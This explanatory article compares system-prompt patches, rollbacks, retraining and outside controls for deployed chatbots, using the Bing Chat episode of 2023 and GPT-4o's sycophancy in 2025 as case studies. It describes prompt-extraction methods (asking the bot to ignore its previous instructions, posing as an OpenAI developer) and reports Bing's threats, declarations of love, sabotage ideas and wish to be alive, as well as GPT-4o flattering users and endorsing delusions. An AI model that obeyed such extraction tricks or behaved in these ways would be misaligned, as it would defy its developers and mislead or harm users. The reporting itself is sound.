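# Changing a deployed AI model's behavior by editing its system prompt instead of retraining it

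## What a system prompt is and why developers edit it first

A system prompt is text that the developer of an AI product places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. It can give the model a name and today's date, set a tone, list the available tools and rule out particular behaviors. Users of chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude usually don't see it. The model itself is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which get their values from training and stay fixed while the product is in use.

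A developer who wants a deployed model to stop doing something can train new weights, or keep the weights and rewrite the system prompt. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have all corrected live products by rewriting the prompt, in one case overnight. Such an edit is called a prompt patch, or hotfix. It is fast because it leaves the weights unchanged, but this also limits what it can fix.

### What happens when someone sends a message

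Each time a chat model replies, it receives the conversation as one long document. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. "System" messages come from OpenAI, "developer" messages from whoever built the application, and "user" messages from the person typing. The list also includes the model's earlier replies and the output of any programs it has run. Names differ between companies and products. Anthropic uses the term "system prompt", while in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the text that does the same job is called the "developer prompt" or "base instructions".

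Software cuts this document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens and the weights, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again until the reply is complete. Write s for the system prompt, x for the conversation so far (including the new message), y for the reply and θ for the weights. The probability of a whole reply is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

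p_θ(y | s, x) = p_θ(y₁ | s, x) × p_θ(y₂ | s, x, y₁) × … × p_θ(yₙ | s, x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Since s appears in every factor, the system prompt influences every word of the reply without fully determining any of them. The same question can therefore get a good answer on Monday and a bad one on Tuesday with nothing changed. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, made this point in a November 2024 interview included in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Askell suggested that some users who thought Claude had got worse had once been lucky with a request that only ever worked half the time.

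A behavior can therefore be treated as a rate. Let B be the set of replies a developer objects to, such as flattering ones. For a message x, the chance of getting one is the sum of p_θ(y | s, x) over all the replies y in B. The rate that matters for a product is the average of that sum over the messages people actually send. A prompt patch changes this rate by replacing the system prompt s with a new text, s′, whereas training replaces the weights θ with new weights, θ′. Either can lower the rate, but neither usually brings it to zero.

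The model carries nothing over from one call to the next. Anthropic describes its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls Claude, as stateless by default, meaning that the software sends the full conversation history with each request. It sends the system prompt each time too, so a patch works quickly. Once the product sends s′, the next reply comes from p_θ(y | s′, x), with no change to the model itself.

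Editing a system prompt works because the model learned to follow instructions during training. OpenAI fine-tuned its models on inputs formatted as conversations, and trains them to give system messages priority over developer messages, and developer messages priority over user messages. A few "root" rules rank above all three, so even a system message may not override them. OpenAI keeps the system level adjustable because some rules should vary with the product or the user's age. It also acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the document that sets out these rules. How reliably a prompt edit works therefore depends on how well the model was trained to follow instructions.

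In a finished product, the system prompt is rarely a single text. Anthropic publishes the core prompts for its Claude apps, and the software developer Simon Willison tracks the changes. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published text. The model's answer described further blocks of instructions for memory, web search and other features, which the product adds when those features are on. Changing a product's settings can therefore change the model's behavior without changing its weights. In the 2024 interview, Askell gave the example of a feature called artifacts. When Anthropic turned it on by default, the system prompt changed, and Claude's behavior changed slightly as a result.

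### Four ways to change a deployed product

Besides editing the prompt, a developer can go back to an older set of weights, train the model further, or put controls around the model. The further training is called post-training and follows the model's initial training on large amounts of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and the company rates them on measures such as correctness, safety, and whether users like them. It then updates the weights to make responses like the higher-rated ones more likely.

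| | What changes | Rough time | How to undo it | What to retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | s, in the products that send it | Hours, plus any testing | Restore the old text | The target behavior, and ordinary tasks under the new text |
| Rollback to older weights | θ, back to an earlier version | About a day | Redeploy the newer weights | The fit between the old model and the current prompt |
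| New post-training | θ, wherever the new model runs | Weeks to months | Roll back to earlier weights | Abilities, safety and manner, across the board |
| Controls outside the model | Which messages reach the model, which model answers, or what the user sees | Hours for a setting, longer for a new filter | Switch off or loosen the control | Missed cases and false alarms |

The times are approximate and come from a few disclosures. The best evidence for the first two rows is from April 2025, when OpenAI edited ChatGPT's prompt in one night and then took about 24 hours to return to the previous model. A rollback also discards the newer version's other improvements, and it only works if an earlier version lacked the fault.

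Rollbacks are also complicated by the fact that prompts are written for particular models. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu, who works on Anthropic's coding agent, explained that Claude Code now uses a different system prompt for each model. A team that restores old weights but keeps the prompt written for the new ones may be running a combination it has never tested.

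OpenAI reported five major post-training updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT between May 2024 and May 2025. Each combined many small adjustments to the training process, which staff had often tested separately. Before release, OpenAI put each candidate through fixed evaluations of mathematics, coding and chat, hands-on sessions with experienced testers, safety evaluations, and a trial with a small number of users. Such broad testing makes sense because the model's parameters affect every reply, so a change meant for one behavior can alter any other. In *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*, the journalist Adi Robertson called steering models predictably in one direction "an expensive and time-consuming process".

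Controls outside the model change neither s nor θ. One common type is a classifier, a smaller AI model that scans conversations for a particular kind of content. In December 2025 Anthropic described one that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts on Claude.ai and shows a banner with helplines, regardless of what Claude has written. Routing is another option. According to claudekit's *Updates*, a third-party changelog, as of June 2026 a safety classifier could decline a request to Claude Fable 5, and the developer's software could then retry it on another Claude model. A product can also cap conversation length, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat in February 2023.

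Outside controls and prompting can overlap. Anthropic's April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, published in its *System Prompts*, tells the model to expect reminders in the middle of a conversation. A classifier outside the model triggers some of these reminders, which add text to the conversation. One reminder, which Anthropic attaches to the end of the user's message, is meant to help Claude follow its instructions in long conversations.

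Developers also combine the methods. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) lists training, prompting and product design changes as ways to make a wordy model briefer, and says the company used all three. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes political even-handedness as a trait that training builds into the model and the system prompt reinforces in every conversation on Claude.ai. After the flattery problem of 2025, OpenAI likewise promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to work on both training and system prompts. Developers differ mostly in the order they use the methods, and they tend to start with the prompt.

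### The developers' reasons

The classic explanation of system prompts is a Twitter thread that Askell posted in March 2024, days after the release of Claude 3, sharing the model's system prompt and explaining each line. Willison (2024) recorded the thread at the time in *The Claude 3 system prompt, explained*, and the sociologist Carrigan reproduced the text in *What makes Claude Claude?* Askell gave two reasons for having a system prompt. It supplies "live" information such as the date, which fixed weights cannot contain, and it lets Anthropic customize the model a little after training and "tweak behaviors until the next finetune".

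The Claude 3 system prompt, which was eight short paragraphs long, shows how a prompt can serve as a stopgap. Anthropic had found Claude somewhat more likely to refuse tasks involving right-wing views than left-wing ones, even when both were well within mainstream debate, and the prompt included a line to counter this. But that line could also make the model too ready to present two sides on questions outside mainstream debate, so the prompt included another line to counter that side effect.

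Askell also said in the November 2024 interview that the system prompt is "cheap to iterate on" and that a developer can often use it to patch problems in the fine-tuned model. (Some transcripts wrongly attribute these remarks to Chris Olah, another Anthropic researcher, who speaks later in the episode.) Askell called this the "less robust but faster" way of solving problems. Following the same thinking, Askell worded some rules strictly to make a behavior less frequent. Askell did not much mind if Claude occasionally opened a reply with "Sure", but banned it outright, hoping it would then happen a couple of percent of the time instead of 20 or 30. Askell added that Anthropic could later train a behavior from the prompt back into the model, which is the idea behind context distillation.

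Both statements date from a time when prompts were short and models needed a lot of instruction. Quick patches are still useful, partly because training still leaves gaps. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why its models don't always behave as intended: training may lag behind a change in the rules, it can accidentally teach the wrong thing, and it can never cover all the rare situations that appear only at scale. Faults of that last kind appear after release, when a fix that takes hours has an obvious advantage over one that takes months, even if the slower fix is better.

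The stopgaps do seem to get removed. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compared Claude Code's prompts from September 2025, found that the text had shrunk from 188 lines to 169, and suggested that some hotfix instructions had gone into the new model's training. This is an outsider's guess based only on the text. The following summer, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), written by Shihipar, reported that the team had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Many of the old rules had guarded against mistakes that newer models make less often. Wu told Willison that older models still get the full prompt.

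Editing has also become a little more formal. Shihipar mentioned in the same conversation that Claude Code's system prompt has an owner who must approve any change. Changing the words takes minutes, but checking them for a careful release now takes hours or days.

### What a prompt edit costs

The first cost of a system prompt is that the model has to process it on every call. In June 2026 Anthropic charged API customers $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5. A 3,000-token system prompt would cost three cents per call, or $300,000 over ten million calls. Caching, which stores the processed form of text that repeats between calls, cut the price of repeated tokens to $1 per million, which would reduce the bill to about $30,000. Adding a 40-token rule would then raise the bill by only $400. Developers have little reason to hesitate over a single rule at that price, so rules accumulate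 and prompts grow long.

Caching makes edits slightly awkward because a cached prefix has to match the new request exactly, and the system prompt sits near the beginning. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* explains that adding even one sentence makes the request miss the cache for the system prompt and every message after it, so the software must process all of that text again. Willison noticed that the Fable 5.1 prompt puts the current date just a few lines from the end, where a part that keeps changing disrupts caching least.

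An instruction in the system prompt also applies to conversations that have nothing to do with the fault it was meant to correct, which is probably a bigger concern than money. Wu advised softening each instruction until it is completely accurate, "because you're giving this prompt to the model 100% of the time". When the team reviewed Claude Code's prompt, it found statements that were right in perhaps 90% of cases. One required the model to verify every change to a user interface, which is sensible for a redesign but wastes effort when the user wants one word replaced. Shihipar also found single requests in which the system prompt, the user's message and other instruction files contained contradictory instructions about code comments. The model generally worked out what the user wanted, but it had to reason through the conflict first.

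A system prompt edit affects only the products that send that prompt to the model. Anthropic states in its prompt archive that updates to the prompts of the Claude apps do not apply to the API, so a company that builds its own service on the same model does not get the correction. This limit can also protect API customers from harmful changes. In spring 2026, three changes to Claude Code and related products, one of them to the system prompt, made Claude perform worse, but customers who called the model directly through the API were not affected.

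The most basic drawback of editing s is that it doesn't change p_θ(y | x), the replies the model would give with no system prompt. When Anthropic evaluated how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm in December 2025, it ran the tests without the system prompt to get a clearer view of the model's "underlying tendencies". A developer who patches a fault by adding a line to the system prompt and later deletes that line, or ships the same weights in a product with a different prompt, should expect to see the fault again.

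## Bing Chat, February 2023: limiting conversation length

In February 2023 Microsoft's new chatbot, Bing Chat, produced threats and declarations of love, although its system prompt contained an instruction to give "informative, visual, logical, and actionable" replies. To address this, Microsoft announced a limit on the length of conversations.

Microsoft presented the new Bing on February 7 and opened it to a limited group of testers (Microsoft, 2023). It combined Microsoft's search engine with a chat feature running on an OpenAI model, which Microsoft later identified as GPT-4. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a document on the product's safeguards last updated in April, calls the system prompt a "metaprompt." In the version described there, Bing sent the metaprompt to the model with every user message, along with the top search results. If the February version worked the same way, the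 model still received the rules with a user's fortieth question.

### The leaked instructions

Users obtained the metaprompt within two days. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, asked the chatbot to ignore its previous instructions and display the text above the conversation, and it replied with a list of rules. Models can invent such lists, so this reply alone was weak evidence that the rules were real. But on February 9 another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same list by posing as an OpenAI developer, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

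The rules gave the chatbot the internal name Sydney and required it to introduce itself as Bing. Willison (2023) published an extract the same day. One rule forbade the chatbot to disclose the name Sydney. Another required it to refuse any request to see or change its rules, because they were "confidential and permanent".

WinBuzzer's *Microsoft's Bing Chat AI Provides Prompt Secrets Following Simple Hack* (2023) reported that by Friday, February 10, the chatbot had stopped giving out the list. Microsoft may have patched the prompt, but the only evidence is the change in behavior, which a filter on incoming messages could also have caused. Liu suspected that the change was small and that ways around it remained. A conversation four days later suggests Liu was right. The chatbot declined to give its code name, but when the user then asked whether the name was Sydney, it replied, "How did you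 know that?"

Microsoft confirmed on February 14 that the rules were genuine. Caitlin Roulston, its director of communications, said in The Verge's *These are Microsoft's Bing AI secret rules* that Sydney was the code name of an earlier chat project and that the company was phasing out the name. She described the rules as "part of an evolving list of controls", which implies that Microsoft was revising the metaprompt but doesn't show which lines it changed or when.

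### Hostile replies and the Roose transcript

Meanwhile, testers were posting hostile replies from the chatbot, and Willison (2023) collected a number of them in *Bing* on February 15. Von Hagen had received one of the worst the day before. He had asked the chatbot what it thought of him, and it had found his tweet about its rules through a web search. Stratechery, the technology analyst Ben Thompson's newsletter, quoted its reply, "My rules are more important than not harming you". The search results probably provoked this reply, and it didn't take a long conversation.

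Thompson tried to reproduce other users' conversations by typing in the same prompts, but it never seemed to work. Thompson wondered whether Microsoft was updating Bing in the meantime, though chance explains the failures at least as well.

The best evidence on long conversations comes from a two-hour session that *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose had with the chatbot on the evening of February 14. Roose (2023) described it in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. The newspaper also printed the whole transcript, including Roose's 61 messages, so readers can count how far into the conversation each behavior began.

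The first 15 replies were mostly harmless. Roose then brought up Carl Jung's "shadow self", the part of a personality that people hide, and asked the chatbot to answer from it and be "as unfiltered as possible". The reply to message 16 was a long list of wishes, including "I want to be alive". Over the next messages, Roose asked which destructive acts this shadow self might enjoy. Software outside the model apparently deleted three of the more alarming replies after they had started to show on screen. It did not delete a list of hacking and sabotage ideas that the chatbot gave after Roose rephrased the question as a hypothetical.

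The chatbot first declared its love for Roose in reply to message 44. Roose then asked to change the subject five times, but 14 of the 17 remaining replies returned to love. In one of the other three, the chatbot gave ordinary shopping advice after Roose asked for help buying a rake, but two messages later it again said it wanted his love.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose the next day that he didn't know why the model had produced those replies, but that the length and range of the conversation might have contributed. He said Microsoft might experiment with limiting conversation lengths.

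### The cap and its loosening

On February 15, Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on the first week of testing, that Bing could become repetitive or give replies outside its "designed tone" in sessions of 15 or more questions. The company said this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. It said it might add a tool for clearing the conversation history.

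Early on February 17, Prakash (2023) reported in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* that the company was considering limits. Later that day, in its next *The new Bing & Edge* post, Microsoft set a maximum of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one user question and Bing's reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the product cleared the history "so the model won't get confused". That explanation fits the session limit better than the daily one, because even the fiftieth question of the day could have at most four others before it in the same session.

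Microsoft raised the limits eight times over the next three and a half months. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* announced the first increase on February 21 and attributed the original cap to a "handful of cases". Mikhail Parakhin, the company's head of advertising and web services, and Yusuf Mehdi, its consumer marketing chief, announced several later increases in tweets. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* reported Parakhin's announcement of a higher daily limit. Parakhin confirmed the move to eight turns per session after users had noticed it, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023). When the limit reached ten, Mehdi credited "steady progress with quality of experience" in a tweet reproduced in Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023). Neowin's *Bing Chat daily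 turn limits expand to 150* (2023) and Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) covered the remaining increases in March, and Microsoft announced the June increase in its release notes.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 | Microsoft |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 | Microsoft |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 | Neowin |
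| March 4 | 8 | 100 | Neowin |
| March 7 | 8 | 120 | Digital Trends |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 | Digital Trends |
| March 13 | 15 | 150 | Neowin |
| March 25 | 20 | 200 | Pureinfotech |
| June 2 | 30 | 300 | Microsoft |

### Why a limit worked where written rules had not

Suppose we split the rate of bad replies by their place in the conversation. Let r₁ be the chance that a first reply is bad, r₂ the chance for a second reply, and so on. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the share of all Bing's replies that come at each place. The overall rate is then

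R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Editing the metaprompt is meant to lower the r's. A limit of five turns instead sets w₆ and every later w to zero, so the model's behavior at turn 16 or turn 44 no longer matters. The limit helps a great deal if bad replies are rare early on and common later, as Microsoft reported and as they appear to be in the Roose transcript. But the transcript is only one conversation, and Roose set its pace. A user who asked about the shadow self in the first turn might have gotten the same replies sooner.

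Longer conversations would be more likely to include a bad reply even if the model never deteriorated. If each reply had a 1% chance of being bad (an invented figure), a 5-turn conversation would have about a 5% chance of containing at least one bad reply, and a 61-turn conversation about 46%. A cap would reduce the number of shocking transcripts, but someone who kept opening new sessions would still get bad replies at the same rate per question.

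More importantly, clearing the history removes the chatbot's earlier replies from its input, where one odd reply makes further odd replies more likely. Most of the replies in the last third of Roose's conversation end with the same three questions, asking whether he believes, trusts and likes the chatbot. The model was continuing a pattern from its earlier output. Starting a new session removes that pattern, whereas a rule in the metaprompt has to compete with it.

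The metaprompt also has less influence as the conversation grows, because it stays the same length while the history fills up with emotional exchanges. Researchers later studied this problem in experiments on instruction drift. Of Microsoft's two explanations, mirroring fits the transcript better than confusion, because the chatbot generally understood what Roose was asking, and he had asked for unfiltered feelings. An essay in the AI Incident Database compares the mirroring to improvised theater, where an actor accepts a partner's premise and builds on it.

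A turn limit does not prevent faults that appear early in a conversation. The chatbot's threat against von Hagen did not depend on a long session, and Roose got it to reveal its code name at the third message, well within the cap.

### What else Microsoft may have changed

The limits are the only part of the fix that Microsoft documented with dates and numbers, but it made other changes too. The April document describes daily changes to the product, including some to its safeguards. In early March Microsoft announced that it had improved behaviors that made replies seem "defensive or adversarial", or that constrained them unnecessarily. It didn't explain how, and a new metaprompt, different filters or an updated model could each account for the improvement.

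Later in February, reporters noticed that the chatbot ended the conversation when they asked about its feelings, another hint that Microsoft had edited the prompt. Users later reportedly extracted instructions for the chatbot to stop replying when it disagreed with the user and to refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience. If those instructions are genuine, Microsoft did patch the prompt against this fault, but when it added them and how much they helped are unknown.

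The rising limits are indirect evidence of other changes. A 15-turn limit would have ended Roose's conversation one message before the reply "I want to be alive". The June limit of 30 would have allowed that reply and the sabotage fantasies, but not the declaration of love. By then Microsoft was allowing sessions twice as long as those in which it had first reported trouble, so it presumably had reason to think the model behaved better. Without a published test of the old and new versions at equal length, nobody outside the company can tell which change was responsible for any improvement.

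### The cost, and what came afterwards

Microsoft expected the cap to inconvenience few people. It said when announcing the limit that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Neither figure gives the share of conversations that ran past five turns, which is the number that matters most here. *The New Bing and Edge*, Mehdi's post on the first month, reported an average of roughly three chats per session, but the cap had been in force for most of that month and would have held the average down.

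The cap most affected users who had long, open-ended conversations. Two days before imposing it, Microsoft had praised the use of chat for general discovery and "social entertainment", which it said it hadn't fully envisioned. Many testers asked Microsoft to bring back longer chats, and Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* described a backlash on social media. Some users called the product useless or complained that Microsoft had "lobotomized" it. At first, ordinary searches also counted toward the daily total, so people who searched a lot had fewer chat turns left.

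Microsoft defended the open preview by saying that internal testing would not typically turn up such long and intricate sessions. However, it had received some warning in November 2022, when a user posted abusive replies from an earlier test version of Sydney on Microsoft's support forum.

Microsoft kept raising the cap instead of replacing it with any single measure. In early March it added a turn counter and a choice of three tones, from "Precise" for short, search-focused answers to "Creative" for longer ones. A year after the launch, when the product had become Copilot, Microsoft (2024) still named the turn limit as its remedy for "conversational drift" and was still evaluating other approaches. In August 2024 Microsoft still told users on one of its pages that each conversation had a limited number of interactions, to keep them "grounded in search". Microsoft describes the 2026 version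 of Copilot as offering a choice of models and taking on multi-step work, but it is unclear whether that version still has a turn limit.

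## GPT-4o, April 2025: a prompt edit, then a return to the old model

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised and agreed with users about almost anything. Flattering or agreeing with people at the expense of truth or their own interests is called sycophancy. OpenAI first edited the system prompt and then, within a day, began returning to the previous version of the model. It thus changed both the prompt s and the weights θ, which Microsoft's turn limit had left alone.

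Users posted examples on Reddit and X. VentureBeat (2025) described one in which ChatGPT said that a joke business idea, selling excrement on a stick, was genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. In a more worrying case, ChatGPT praised the clarity and self-trust of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) reported the chief executive's promise of a fix on April 29. By OpenAI's count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

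### From Thursday to Tuesday

OpenAI published a timeline on May 2. The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It didn't announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see the model wasn't behaving as they wanted. Late that night they edited the system prompt. On Monday, April 28, they started moving ChatGPT back to the previous GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

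The old weights came back, but the old prompt apparently did not. A user extracted ChatGPT's prompt on May 6 and posted it as *openai-chatgpt4o-20250506* (2025), and it still contained wording from the Sunday night edit. ChatGPT therefore seems to have gone through these combinations:

| Period in 2025 | Weights | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 24 | Previous version | Probably the old text |
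| April 24 to 27 | April update, as it reached users | Old text |
| Night of April 27 to about April 29 | April update, then a growing share of the previous version | New text |
| From about April 29 | Previous version | New text |

For less than a day, the prompt edit was the only remedy. By Tuesday, most people who noticed an improvement were seeing the combined effect of the edit and the return to the old model, so no one can tell from their impressions how well the edit itself worked. OpenAI said it made the edit to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", but gave no measurements.

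The prompt edit could make flattering replies less frequent, but it left the tendency in the weights. Rolling back to the old model could remove whatever the April training had added, but it also removed that update's improvements, including better use of memory and fresher data.

Even after both steps, the model would still receive its own earlier flattery as input if a user continued an old conversation. Bing Chat had similarly kept receiving its declarations of love until the history was gone. The training process that had caused the fault would cause it again unless OpenAI changed that too.

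### What a rollback offers

Like retraining, a rollback changes the model's weights, but it doesn't require waiting for new training. OpenAI also knew far more about the old version than it could have about a hurriedly retrained one, because the public had been using the old version until a few days earlier.

However, the rollback removed only the sudden increase in sycophancy. The Decoder reported that OpenAI went back to the March version of ChatGPT, which also had sycophancy problems. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), traced one of the first warning signs to March, when Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them.

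How long users have had a model also matters when a company withdraws it. OpenAI returned to the old model after only a few days, before many people could have come to rely on the April version. It had more trouble withdrawing GPT-4o altogether in August, when users had been attached to it for much longer.

### The old and new prompts

OpenAI did not publish either prompt. The texts come from a well-known hacker who uses the names Pliny the Liberator and elder_plinius. Fortune (2025) reported that the hacker claimed to have tricked the updated model into revealing its instructions. Willison (2025) put the two versions side by side in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*.

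| | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Adapt to the user's tone and preference, and try to "match the user's vibe" | "Engage warmly yet honestly" and be direct |
| Praise | Nothing in the replaced passage | Avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" |
| Style of conversation | Natural and authentic, with "genuine curiosity" | Professional, with "grounded honesty" that represents OpenAI and its values |

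Extracted prompts may be inaccurate. The user who obtained the May 6 text first got generic answers, then a version the user labeled "simulated", and then what looked like the real prompt. Still, two separate extractions contain the phrase "Engage warmly yet honestly", which the model is unlikely to have learned from the public discussion because its training data ended in June 2024. An OpenAI employee also confirmed that the company had changed the system message.

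The old wording made the model's tone depend on the user's. A user excited about a business plan would tend to get excitement back, and an angry one might get anger. This resembles the mirroring that Microsoft had blamed for some of Bing Chat's behavior, except that here the developer had asked for it. The new wording sets one tone for everyone and explicitly rules out flattery that is "ungrounded" or sycophantic, which still allows deserved praise.

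But the new wording addresses problems other than flattery only through its general call for honesty. OpenAI wrote on May 2 that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, all of which a reply can do without flattering the user.

Later experiments suggest how much such an instruction can achieve. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in multi-turn conversations, first with a baseline system prompt and then with one that told the model to prioritize accuracy. Sycophancy fell clearly in all eight. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra gave sycophantic replies in 27.4% of the relevant scenarios under the baseline prompt and 3.1% under the accuracy prompt. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 64.4% to 7.4%.

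The same prompt also made the models colder. *FIGS* included 110 scenarios in which the user had feelings that deserved acknowledgment. GPT-6-Astra failed 0.9% of these under the baseline and 15.5% under the accuracy prompt. For GPT-5.6-Sol, another OpenAI model, the failure rate rose from 0.9% to 25.5%. About half of the new failures were severe. These models are much newer than GPT-4o, so the figures are not estimates of what happened in April 2025, but they show that a short instruction can sharply reduce sycophancy while making a model worse at acknowledging users' feelings.

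Hours after the rollback, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, answered questions on Reddit. According to VentureBeat, she said that system prompts can shape tone and adherence to policy but are too blunt to reliably steer nuanced behavior, such as disagreeing gracefully, so OpenAI was relying more on training. The *FIGS* results support her view. The accuracy prompt had a large effect, but the models became worse at telling comfort that a user needed from flattery. OpenAI may have put "warmly" next to "honestly" to avoid that side effect.

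### Two explanations for the fault

OpenAI's staff gave two explanations of what had gone wrong. On April 28, the employee Aidan McLaughlin announced the first fix on X and wrote that OpenAI had launched the update with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects". By that explanation, the prompt was at fault, and McLaughlin called the new prompt the "antidote".

OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to training. On April 29, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On May 2, it said that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this reward could favor flattery. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which until then had "been holding sycophancy in check".

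Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look good separately can cause harm together. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the total score 0.08 toward the flattering one. With any one change, the honest reply still leads by 0.12, so separate tests would show no reversal. With two, it leads by 0.04. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.04, and reinforcement learning starts to make flattery more common.

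OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

Many people at first blamed the system prompt, probably because it was the only part they could see. On April 30, Willison noted in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”* that OpenAI had not confirmed whether removing the "vibe" line was part of the fix, but he decided to believe it was because OpenAI had not denied it. He later added a correction saying that OpenAI had ruled out the line as the cause and that other observers had reported it had been in the prompt for much longer.

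Some evidence supports that longer history. A prompt dated April 16 for two other ChatGPT models, o3 and o4-mini, has nearly the same line about matching the user's vibe (elder-plinius, 2025). So OpenAI was using the wording in ChatGPT at least eight days before the bad update. If GPT-4o had it too, as the observers said, the line alone can't explain why the model's behavior changed so suddenly on April 24 and 25.

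The two explanations are compatible if the prompt made a fault in the weights worse. An instruction to match the user's tone might raise the rate of sycophantic replies only slightly when training has discouraged flattery, and much more when training has rewarded it. McLaughlin would then be right that changing the prompt helped, and the company would be right that training caused the sudden change. The idea that the prompt was the whole cause does not fit the evidence.

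Even if the new prompt reduced sycophancy, that would not prove that the old prompt had caused it. The accuracy prompt in *FIGS* reduced sycophancy in models whose baseline prompt had not asked for it. To identify the cause, OpenAI would have to run the same questions through all four combinations of old and new weights with old and new prompts. Its two statements give no sycophancy rates for any of these combinations.

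### Why the review missed it

The update did well in most parts of OpenAI's usual review. The fixed evaluations generally looked good, as did the A/B test, which compared two versions among a small number of users. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process.

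This gap was odd because OpenAI's Model Spec already had a whole section saying that the model shouldn't be sycophantic, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune. Testing for sycophancy was also feasible. By the time VentureBeat covered the rollback, an outside developer, Tim Duffy, had built syco-bench, a benchmark for comparing sycophancy across models.

A more basic weakness of the A/B test was that it partly measured what training had rewarded. Its measures included thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product, and OpenAI had just added thumbs-up ratings to the training reward. A flattering model would do well on both. Adding more users would have made the result more precise but no less misleading. A longer test might have helped if people grew tired of the praise, and OpenAI said in its first statement that it had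 not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The remaining check was hands-on testing by experienced testers, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Accounts of what the testers said differ. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and that some said the model "felt" slightly off.

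The *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and found a clearer warning, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but A/B tests showed that users kept coming back, and the team was overruled. The Decoder adds that the version was called "HH" internally and that the team's check had found it too sycophantic.

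The two accounts agree that OpenAI released the model because its numbers were good, even though expert testers were uneasy. OpenAI has called this "the wrong call". The accounts disagree on how specific the testers' warning was, which affects how OpenAI should change its process. If the testers had only a vague feeling, OpenAI mainly needed a sycophancy test. If they named the problem and managers released the model anyway, managers might have ignored a test too, unless a bad result could stop a release.

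At the time, such a result probably could not have blocked the launch. OpenAI's blocking safety evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. It used its evaluations of faults such as hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025), a post on an academic statistics blog, similarly stated that signals of a model's general behavior and personality could not block a launch the way tests for catastrophic risks could.

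### What OpenAI promised to change

In its May 2 account, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It said it would do so based on indirect measurements or testers' judgments, even when A/B tests looked good. This was the most important promise because it addressed the decision to release the update.

OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and would give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers would try a model before wider release. It said it would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. In its first statement, it had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback and to let users choose among several default personalities.

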